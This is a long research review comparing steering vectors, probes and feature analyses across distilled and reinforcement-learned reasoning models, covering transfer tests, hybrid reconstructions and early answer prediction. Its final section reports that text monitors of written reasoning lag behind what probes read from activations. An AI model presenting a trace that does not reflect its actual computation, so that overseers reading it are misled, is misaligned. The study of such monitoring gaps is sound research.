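In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested how much reinforcement learning can achieve without changing a model's weights. They froze all the weights and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream. The model earned a reward for giving the correct answer in a required box. For Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves 131,072 trainable parameters, less than 0.002% of the model. If such vectors match full training, most of the improvement must be available from computations that the frozen layers can already perform.

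The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, after training on other MATH problems. The last column is the vectors' gain divided by the gain from full training.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Only vectors trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
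| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

The researchers also trained and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors recovered at least about 80% of the gain. Where they fell short of the full gain, LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, usually recovered most of the rest.

These percentages probably overstate how much reasoning ability the vectors brought out. A starting score near 1% suggests that a model often fails to give its answer in the required form, which training can fix without improving the reasoning. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the result above 100% occurred because training fewer parameters prevented overfitting, but they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full training might have scored higher with other settings.

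Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, repeated the comparison with two models and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3% to 42.9%, while full training reached 43.8%. They raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 11.7% to 25.8%, while full training reached 26.4%. In each model, the vectors recovered about 96% of the gain from full training. But the starting scores come from quite random sampling. Without the vectors or further training, the models scored 24.8% and 21.5% when they always chose the most probable token. Less random token choice could therefore account for about a third of the gain in Qwen and two thirds in Llama.

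To see what the vectors do, the researchers trained them separately, each at a single layer with the other layers unchanged. In Qwen, the best single-layer vectors were at middle layers and reached about 40%. A vector at the last layer recovered just over half of the gain from full training, mainly by making the response more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without a vector, gave about three quarters of the same improvement. In Llama, the favoured opening was "Step", and the last-layer effect was weaker. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer also promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", perhaps discouraging the model from finishing too early.

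A large part of the recovered gain thus comes from how the answer starts, which has little to do with backtracking. The middle-layer vectors may be more closely related to reasoning, but their mechanisms were harder for Sinii and colleagues to locate.

These vectors are also not interchangeable with Ward and colleagues' vector, which is an average of existing activations rather than the result of training to maximise reward. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on nine behaviours in 18 models. Trained vectors scored 0.68 overall for producing the intended behaviour, and the best extracted direction scored 0.17. The T-Tech results show that a frozen model can do much better at mathematics with a few added vectors, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning uses the direction that Ward and colleagues extracted.

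The T-Tech researchers then tested vector transfer. They trained a full set of vectors on one model (the donor) and added it to another of the same size and family (the recipient), scoring each transfer as

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with donor's vectors} - \text{accuracy without vectors}}{\text{accuracy with recipient's own vectors} - \text{accuracy without vectors}}$$

A score of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, and a negative score means they did harm.

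| Donor and recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to mathematics version | 0.36 | 0.32 | |
| Mathematics version to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | |
| Instruction-tuned to mathematics version | 0.21 | 0.05 | |
| Mathematics version to instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.34 | |

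The researchers take this as evidence that further training largely preserves the directions. The first row of the table fits that claim, since vectors trained on a base model kept between 55% and 94% of their benefit in its instruction-tuned descendant. But the claim overstates the results in the rest of the table. Across all 14 transfers, the median share of the benefit kept was only 34%, even though the models in a family share an ancestor and have activations of the same length. None of the recipients is a distilled reasoning model, so these transfers do not connect distillation with reinforcement learning either.

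### From a distilled model to its reinforcement-learned descendants

A more direct test is to take a vector from a distilled reasoning model and add it to models that were later trained from it with reinforcement learning. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) extracts a vector for reflection from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and adds it unchanged to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B.

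Both recipients started from that same student. According to Berkeley Sky Computing Lab's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the developers trained DeepScaleR from it using what they describe as scaled-up reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B* also lists it as the starting model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning, which used rewards that a program can check.

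Zhuang and colleagues started from SEAL, a method that finds reflective paragraphs by searching for words such as "wait" and "verify". They suspected that many of these matches were accidental, so they had the student continue ten times from the text before each of 541 matches. In 292 cases, none of the continuations showed the behaviour again. They kept the 36 cases where at least eight did, and computed the difference in mean activations between those paragraphs and ordinary working. From this difference they removed four directions associated with the content of the question. To make the models reflect less, they subtracted a multiple of the resulting direction at paragraph breaks, at layer 20 of 28.

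| Model | MATH-500, no steering | SEAL vector | Filtered vector | Reflection words per response, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% | 39.1 and 10.7 |
| Nemotron | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% | 76.9 and 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 35.1 and 14.5 |

The vector kept its effect on reflection. The "after" counts are for the filtered vector, which removed about half of the reflection words in Nemotron and more than half in DeepScaleR. It also raised accuracy by 15.4 and 8.6 percentage points. The smaller gains in the paper's abstract, 5.0 and 6.0 points, are measured against the SEAL vector.

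The accuracy gains probably come mostly from more responses finishing within the token limit. Zhuang and colleagues stopped every response after 4,096 tokens, and an unfinished response usually contains no final answer. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, steering raised the source model from 18.2% to 50.4%, a much larger gain than under the longer limit. *MathMind*, a model card for another mathematics model, lists 82.8% for the unsteered student and 87.8% for DeepScaleR on the same benchmark. Both figures are higher than the steered scores in the table, though the evaluation settings may differ in ways other than the token limit. The vector made the models reason more briefly when tokens were limited, but there is little reason to think it made them reason better.

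Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared architecture and similar training data. The shared starting weights are a more specific explanation, and they make this the easiest case for carry-over. The vector already worked in the network before reinforcement learning, so it would keep working if training left the relevant connections mostly intact. The models' activations have the same length, and each coordinate started with the same meaning. The text domain is also the same, and neither the extraction nor the test involves tools. The main results for the two recipients don't include comparisons with a random direction or with a vector extracted from the recipients themselves, so we cannot tell how much of its effect the borrowed vector lost.

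Still, this result partly addresses the objection to Ward and colleagues' experiment, because it shows that a steering vector can remain usable when reinforcement learning follows distillation, at least in two small models. It is much weaker evidence about models that go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since they skip distillation. Whether distillation and reinforcement learning produce different internal changes is a separate dispute.

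### Carrying a direction to larger models

Transferring a direction between models of different sizes requires a translation between their activations. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction for reducing doubt in Qwen3-1.7B and transferred it to three larger Qwen3 models, up to the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The direction came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took one correct solution and found 35 points just before the model began a paragraph with a word such as "Wait". At each point, the description ended with a prediction of the next text. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one that the derivation would continue, rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description, and took the difference. The average of these differences, scaled to length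 1, is the direction $N$.

To translate it, Vitenko ran the same text through the small and the large model and fitted a linear map by ridge regression, which limits the size of the fitted weights:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx W h_{\text{small}} + b, \qquad N_{\text{large}} = \frac{W N}{\lVert W N \rVert}$$

The offset $b$ drops out because $N$ represents a change between two activations. During generation, Vitenko added $N_{\text{large}}$ at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens, tuning the strength separately for each model. The table shows results on 400 MATH questions. The training column follows the Qwen Team's account, which lists the three smaller models as distilled.

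| Model | Training | Accuracy before steering | Change in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | Distillation | 90.2% | −2.1 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 97.8% | −0.1 | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Distillation | 99.0% | −0.6 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Includes reinforcement learning | 99.2% | −0.8 | 35.1% |

At every model size, steering removed 88% to 92% of the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt. The maps alone do not explain this, because random directions sent through them made responses 3% to 7% longer. In the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, the borrowed direction saved more tokens than a difference-of-means direction built from the larger model's own activations, which saved 26.7% and 25.9%.

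On 128 competition problems, the same steering lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 points (5.6 in the flagship). The direction controls how much the models check, but it doesn't separate useful checks from wasted ones. Vitenko's measure of doubt counts only English expressions. At full steering strength, the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems, so some checking may have gone uncounted.

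The flagship result matters most for the carry-over argument because the direction moved from a small distilled model to a much larger one trained partly by reinforcement learning. It falls between method transfer and vector transfer because the direction came from the small model, but Vitenko needed activations from the large model to fit the map and trial runs to choose the strength.

Distillation could also explain the result, without inheritance from a base model. It trained the small Qwen3 models to match larger ones in the same family, so they may have learned their teachers' way of representing doubt, regardless of what the base models had in common. Vitenko tested no base models and no models outside the Qwen3 family, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

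## The case against: distillation and reinforcement learning change a model differently

The carry-over argument holds only if distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning use inherited directions in similar ways. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine reasoning models, including the reinforcement-learned ones that their 2025 steering study had left out. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, while distillation installs new ones. If they are right, an explanation of how a distilled model works might not hold for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

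### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

The researchers tried to reconstruct each reasoning model as a "hybrid" of its base model and a handful of steering vectors. If the hybrid solves nearly as many problems as the reasoning model, the base model probably already had most of the necessary abilities.

They began by sorting sentences into types. Each reasoning model answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects, and the researchers averaged the activations within each sentence of its reasoning. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the averages and selected ones with only 5 to 15 features, at most three of them active at a time, so each feature had to stand for a broad type of sentence. A language model named the types from examples. The types for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B include "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". The types don't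 seem to be accidents of training, since 93% of the features matched on average when the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds.

The next step was to find a vector for each type that produces it in the base model. The researchers had the base model read the reasoning model's answers, and noted every position where the base model's most probable next token differed from the one the reasoning model had written. At each of these disagreements, the autoencoder assigned a category $c$ from the reasoning model's activation. The researchers then changed the base model's activation $h$ at a layer about 37% of the way through the network:

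$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\, v_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the category vector, and $\alpha$ is a strength that a small auxiliary network computes from $h$. Training adjusted the vectors and the auxiliary network to make the reasoning model's token more probable, and did not change the base model's weights.

To write an answer, the hybrid runs both models on the same text and uses the next token if they agree on it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activation selects a category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's steering vector added.

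For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B failed a MATH-500 problem whose answer is 17. The hybrid built from it and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried specific values until it reached 17. The researchers steered the hybrid at about 12% of its tokens.

### How much the hybrids recovered

The main measure is the share of the accuracy difference between base and reasoning model that the hybrid makes up:

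$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On MATH-500, the reinforcement-learned model with 32 billion parameters gives

$$\frac{81.8 - 61.1}{95.8 - 61.1} = \frac{20.7}{34.7} \approx 60\%$$

and the distilled model of the same size gives

$$\frac{66.4 - 61.0}{97.5 - 61.0} = \frac{5.4}{36.5} \approx 15\%$$

The table shows all nine pairs. The last column averages the gap recovered over MATH-500, GSM8K and 1,000 further problems from MATH.

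| Reasoning model | Base, MATH-500 | Hybrid, MATH-500 | Reasoning, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distilled** | | | | | |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −2% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 19% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 20% |
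| **Reinforcement learning only** | | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 68% |
| **Supervised, then reinforcement learning** | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 20% |

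Venhoff and colleagues summarise these results as 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The twelve reinforcement-learning results do average 76%, but the twelve distilled results average about 8.5%, so the contrast is slightly larger than they report. The distilled average rises to 11% if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled.

The averages hide differences between model sizes. On MATH-500, the hybrids recovered 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest reinforcement-learned models, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. The larger models' hybrids did no worse in absolute terms. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid gained 20.7 points and the half-billion one gained 8.9, but the larger model's gap was nearly four times as wide. On GSM8K, whose problems are easier, recovery stayed above 70% at every size and reached 94% at 32 billion parameters. Timing alone may therefore explain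 most of what reinforcement learning adds on easy problems, but about half of the larger models' gain on harder problems remains unexplained.

Of these models, QwQ-32B is the most relevant to agents. Like Qwen3-235B-A22B, it had supervised training on written reasoning before reinforcement learning, and its hybrid gained 5.4 points on MATH-500, the same gain as the distilled model's hybrid. Imitating written reasoning at some stage may therefore be what separates the models in these results, since reinforcement learning does not. Most large models whose training is publicly documented did imitate written reasoning.

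### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones it needs, using the reinforcement-learned models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Results are averaged over MATH-500 and GSM8K, and the full method recovers about 77% in each model.

| Change to the method | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length replace the category vectors | −28% and −13% |
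| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random categories, with the trained vectors | 20% to 28% |
| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

Both the vectors and the choice of which one to use clearly matter. But a disagreement between the two models can mark a wrong digit as well as a missed chance to check, so the hybrid receives some information about both the content of the solution and when to use each type of reasoning. That may be why even randomly chosen categories recovered some of the gap. They did about as well as the full method did for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students.

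The distilled hybrids had access to the same kind of information and still recovered little, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to the category vectors. They reason that the two kinds of model are otherwise similar, both in accuracy at a given size and in the quality of their sentence categories. Accuracy is similar at 32 billion parameters, but at 1.5 billion the distilled student solved 93.4% of MATH-500 and the reinforcement-learned model 58.6%. Those two models also have different base models, since the student began as Qwen2.5-Math. The evidence on category quality is weaker still, because the published scores are rescaled within each model. They can be used to find the best settings for one model, but not to compare the quality of categories between models.

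The researchers acknowledge that low recovery could reflect "limitations in our category vector optimization" instead of new mechanisms. One sign of such limitations is that, on MATH-500, 82% of the steering for the 14-billion-parameter student used a single category, "Problem Restatement", and another 17% used "Metacognitive Markers". Two vectors can hardly represent everything this student learned. The students also write in R1's conversational style, which differs from the base model's. Many disagreements between student and base model are therefore probably about phrasing, and vectors trained on them may capture style at the expense of reasoning. This would also help explain why the vectors for the reinforcement-learned models reached a much lower training loss, a second result the researchers cite.

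Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with other measurements. Venhoff and colleagues report 93.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student with a stated limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, but Zhuang and colleagues measured 60.8% for the same model with twice as many tokens. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 90.7% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 95.8% in the table, and wrote about 4,200 tokens per problem on average. They also measured 70.1% for the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, without a prompt template, which is about 9 points above its score in the table. Some of the reinforcement-learned hybrid's gain may therefore come from getting the base model to answer properly, much as one of Sinii and colleagues' vectors worked mainly by changing how the response begins.

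Even so, the contrast at 32 billion parameters is hard to dismiss. All three reasoning models of that size started from Qwen2.5-32B, and the base scores are within 0.2 points of each other. The hybrid gained about four times as many points with the model trained by reinforcement learning as with either of the other two, and this comparison doesn't depend on the reasoning models' own scores.

Still, a hybrid can fail even when the base model already has some of the relevant directions. The hybrid for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student closed none of the gap on average, yet Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in the student's base model.

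### Training one base model both ways

The nine models come from several developers, who used different data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B in two ways each on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised version of each model imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. The reinforcement-learning version wrote eight attempts per problem and earned a reward for a correct final answer.

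Both methods raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 26.0% to 68.4% with supervised training and to 77.0% with reinforcement learning. But on SciQ, a set of science questions, supervised training lowered the score from 78.5% to 51.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5%.

Shi and colleagues compared the models internally by training crosscoders on the middle layer. They used Baek and Tegmark's ratio, which is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one found only in the trained model. Most features were shared after both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training also produced a substantial number with ratios above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few at either extreme. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

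Features from two separate crosscoders do not correspond to each other, so the researchers also trained one crosscoder on all three models at once. For each feature they computed the share of its total size that belongs to each model. For the reinforcement-learned model this is

$$\text{MAS}_R = \frac{\lVert d^{R} \rVert}{\lVert d^{O} \rVert + \lVert d^{S} \rVert + \lVert d^{R} \rVert}$$

where $d^O$, $d^S$ and $d^R$ are the feature's directions in the base, supervised and reinforcement-learned models. A feature of equal size in all three scores one third. If its direction had length 1 in the base model, 1 in the reinforcement-learned model and 8 in the supervised model, the supervised model's share would be 0.8. Again, many features belonged mostly to the supervised model and far fewer to the reinforcement-learned one.

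This agrees with the nine-pair study, and the common starting point makes it a stronger comparison in one respect. However, the two models' training differed in other ways. They trained on the same problems, but only the supervised model saw another model's solutions, and its learning rate was 50 times as high. The reinforcement-learned model may have kept more of its base model's features partly because each update changed its weights less. These settings are ordinary for the two methods, so the difference probably occurs in practice too, but it can't be attributed to the reward alone. Half of the crosscoder's training text also consisted of traces by DeepSeek-R1, which are probably closer to the supervised model's writing, so the crosscoder had less opportunity to find features peculiar to the reinforcement-learned model.

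Shi and colleagues' further claim about how features develop during training is harder to accept. They compared the 50 most model-specific features at five checkpoints. The supervised model's list stayed much the same, while the reinforcement-learned model's list changed almost completely until late in training. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that the same feature number can refer to different features in different crosscoders. They don't explain how they matched features across checkpoints. If few features are specific to the reinforcement-learned model, the top 50 may also be nearly tied, and small fluctuations could reorder them.

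The researchers then looked for features responsible for the gains outside mathematics. On five question-answering benchmarks, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learned model on these questions in every benchmark, which left 50 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion one. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learned models miss between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high fixed value made the base models answer between 12.5% and 56% of the questions correctly.

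These interventions show less than the percentages suggest. The questions were selected so that the reinforcement-learned model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so a disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a base model that dropped its wrong answer and picked another at random would be right a third of the time. The gains on OpenBookQA were 12.5% and 36.3%. Shi and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the features they found.

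### A steering direction that stopped working

If distillation changes how a model uses its directions, steering that works in an ordinary model might fail in a distilled one. Liu and Sreedhar describe such a failure in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. They wrote 470 questions that invite errors familiar from psychology, such as ignoring base rates. Each question has a tempting wrong answer, called the lure. They trained a linear probe on activations from just before the model starts to respond, then added the probe's direction to the model's activations throughout generation.

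In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the three kinds of question where the model was most vulnerable, the intervention steadily raised the share of lure answers from 31% with the strongest push one way to 69% with the strongest push the other way. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same intervention at four layers produced only small, irregular changes, with a range of 5 points at layer 31, although a probe could still detect the distinction in that model's activations.

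The study's conclusion covers only one kind of intervention, a fixed vector at unit scale. The student's activations may differ in size, so the same vector could have a relatively weaker effect. The student also writes a long chain of reasoning, in which it may recover from steering that would determine a short answer. Stronger or better-timed steering might still work. The study is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because it compares an instruction-tuned model with a distilled one. It shows that a direction can lose its effect between models with the same architecture and a common ancestor, and there is no reason to assume that this is less likely between a distilled model and an agent.

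### A comparison that may involve no reinforcement learning

A study of reasoning in 11 languages seems to offer another contrast at 32 billion parameters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, wanted to know whether models work out an answer before they write it down. They cut each reasoning trace off after a fraction $r$ of its steps and asked the model for the answer immediately. With $a(r)$ the accuracy at that point, and $g(r)$ the share of correct cases in which the answer already appears in the visible text, they defined a latent reasoning score:

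$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\, dr$$

The score is high if the model can give the right answer before the trace contains it. A cut-off where accuracy is 0.6 and the trace already contains the answer in a quarter of the correct cases contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The table gives the English results on MGSM, a set of 250 school-level word problems. The first two numeric columns are the averages of $a(r)$ and $g(r)$ over all cut-offs.

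| Model | Average accuracy | Answer already in trace | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The large difference between the last two rows may not reflect a difference in training method. Liu and colleagues describe Nemotron-32B as trained by reinforcement learning, but the source they cite for the model gives reason to doubt this. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 3.2 million written solutions with long reasoning, another 1.7 million solutions that include code execution, and a pipeline for training models to select the best of several solutions. Its summary of the recipe does not mention reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model was trained by supervised learning on written solutions,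 as the R1 student was, though it does not rule out reinforcement learning.

If so, the table compares two models that both learned by imitation, and their scores still differ by a factor of nearly five. Differences between two reasoning models are then weak evidence about reinforcement learning unless it is clear how each was trained. Nemotron's low score also doesn't show that it computes less internally. Liu and colleagues found that it often writes the correct answer within the first 20% of its steps and then keeps reflecting. Once the answer is in the text, the model's internal knowledge of it adds little to the score.

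### Differences in what the models write

A simpler reason to expect different activations is the text the models produce. Hu and colleagues compared distillation with zero-RL (reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model). They trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems and compared it with three zero-RL models that other groups had trained from the same base.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per response, AIME 2024 |
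|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 920 | 61.2% | 13,975 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6% | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9% | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3% | 1,182 |
| Base model | | 16.8% | 1,148 |

The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. DAPO-32B almost never used these words in its answers, which followed a step-by-step plan much like the base model's. The other zero-RL models were similar. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o count two behaviours that don't depend on particular words: trying a different approach and monitoring one's own progress. On AIME 2024, the distilled model averaged 7.9 and 7.6 instances per response, respectively, more than any of the zero-RL models. Its responses were also longer, which accounts for part of the difference.

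When the researchers prevented the distilled model from writing its distinctive words, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell to 50.3% and the two counts fell by about 40%. It sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same change of direction, so the behaviour depends only partly on the words. Activation methods that locate reflection by searching for "wait", as several of those used on the R1 students do, would find almost nothing to analyse in DAPO-32B.

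This does not hold for reinforcement learning in general. In the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero, such words became several times as frequent over training. The task also matters. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a reasoning trace as a tree of partial solutions and tracks how the model moves around it. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, its successive attempts were further apart in the tree. After Qwen3-8B was trained the same way on mathematics problems, its attempts were closer together and succeeded more often. Training strengthened whichever behavior suited the task, so training on tool use could produce a different pattern again.

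QwQ-32B is a mixed case because its training included a supervised stage as well as reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues, who call it the RL-trained model in their comparison, found that it explored more, verified more and continued longer after reaching an answer than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It differs from the zero-RL models in both respects measured so far, since it writes a lot of reflection and its hybrid recovers little. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reward makes models more reflective, depending on whether they took Open-Reasoner-Zero or QwQ-32B as their example of reinforcement learning.

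### What follows for transfer

These results mainly weaken the case for mechanism transfer. Suppose a researcher finds that a student backtracks because distillation added a feature that produces "wait" in response to doubt. A zero-RL model from the same base may have no such feature, and its occasional corrections may come from computations that the base model already performed. Conversely, the account in which training only teaches timing works well for small reinforcement-learned models on school mathematics, but that does not justify applying it to the students or to QwQ-32B.

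The implication for large agents is less clear. If they had a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B is the closest of the nine models to them, and its recovery is low, like the students'. This mildly supports generalising from students to large agents. But low recovery only means that the base model and a few vectors could not reproduce the reasoning model. Two models can fail this test for different reasons, so the result doesn't show that QwQ-32B and the students share a mechanism.

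A method can transfer between models that do not share a mechanism. Venhoff and colleagues applied one autoencoder procedure to all nine models, whatever their training, and obtained a readable list of sentence types for each. The distilled models' poor recovery came from vectors placed in their base models, so it is not evidence against vectors fitted in the distilled models themselves, which the 2025 study had already shown to work. However, the new model must show the behaviour often enough to supply examples, and some zero-RL models may not. A refitted probe may also detect a distinction without providing a direction that steers the model, as Liu and Sreedhar found.

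## What larger models show under the same tests

Apart from Vitenko's test on the Qwen3 flagship, the experiments described so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran one protocol on DeepSeek-R1, the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, and four Qwen models distilled from R1, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested how early in a trace one can tell which answer the model will eventually give. If the activations already contain the answer while the text is still going through the options, the written reasoning is a poor guide to what the model is computing.

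The researchers used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and they kept 5,280 of its questions after removing faulty ones. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond usually take several steps to answer.

### Three ways to read the answer early

Each method uses the trace up to some point to predict the letter the model will finally choose, correct or not.

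An attention probe makes the prediction from activations. The probes described earlier classify a single activation, but this one takes the activations of all tokens so far, at one layer, and learns which tokens to weight most. In its simplest form, the score for answer $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(v_c \cdot a_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot a_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot a_s)}$$

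Here $a_t$ is the activation for token $t$, $v_c$ is a learned direction for answer $c$, and $q$ is a learned vector that determines the weights $\alpha_t$. The researchers trained one probe per layer and reported the best layer. They cut the training traces at random points so that the probes could not rely on being near the end.

Forced answering works much as it does in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' multilingual study. The researchers cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer immediately. In this case, they compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. If the model already gives its eventual answer when interrupted, it can use the information, which a probe alone cannot show.

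The text monitor is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads only the written reasoning. Its instructions are to infer where the reasoning is heading without solving the question, and to return "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign. When the other two methods predict the answer well and the monitor does not, the text lags behind the model's internal computation.

### Why one token was not enough

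Boppana and colleagues also tried a linear probe on single tokens in R1. Averaged over all positions in the MMLU-Redux traces, it predicted the final answer 31.9% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance. The attention probe reached 88.0%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored only 28.2%, so the attention probe's extra flexibility does not by itself explain its higher accuracy.

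The linear probe seems to fail because it can't select which tokens to read. The attention probe also reads the answer along fixed directions, but it can pick out the tokens where those directions are informative. If only 20 of 1,000 tokens carry clear information about the answer, a probe that has to predict it from any single token will usually fail.

Researchers who apply a method from small models to larger ones should therefore be careful with negative results. Someone who tried only the linear probe on R1 would have concluded that its activations contain almost no information about the coming answer. But the published comparison covers only R1, so it is unclear whether linear probes do any better in the students. The task is also harder than those in most of the student studies, which took activations from near where a behaviour occurs.

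Some evidence suggests that probes on small models also need to pool activations across layers and tokens. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify which steps of a mathematical solution the model needs to reach the right answer. They used the same procedure on models distilled from R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and GPT-OSS-20B. Probes that used all layers, averaged over the tokens of a step, were at least 80% accurate in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on a single layer or token position were less accurate.

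This is a good example of method transfer, since one procedure worked for both distilled models and a somewhat larger model trained with reinforcement learning. Nikankin and colleagues also had each model read the others' solutions, and found that the reading model's activations predicted which steps the other model needed about as well as the other model's own activations did. But they trained a new probe for each pairing, so this is not vector transfer. All the problems were in math.

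### The answer is readable earlier in larger models

On MMLU-Redux, the final answer was readable sooner in larger R1-family models. The table gives the best layer's accuracy, averaged over all positions in each trace.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Course over the trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | 55.4% | Near chance at first, with a sharp rise in the second half |
| R1 student, 7B | 64.5% | Fairly flat, with a late rise |
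| R1 student, 14B | 71.8% | Fairly flat, with a late rise |
| R1 student, 32B | 73.4% | Fairly flat, with a late rise |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% | High early on, then level |

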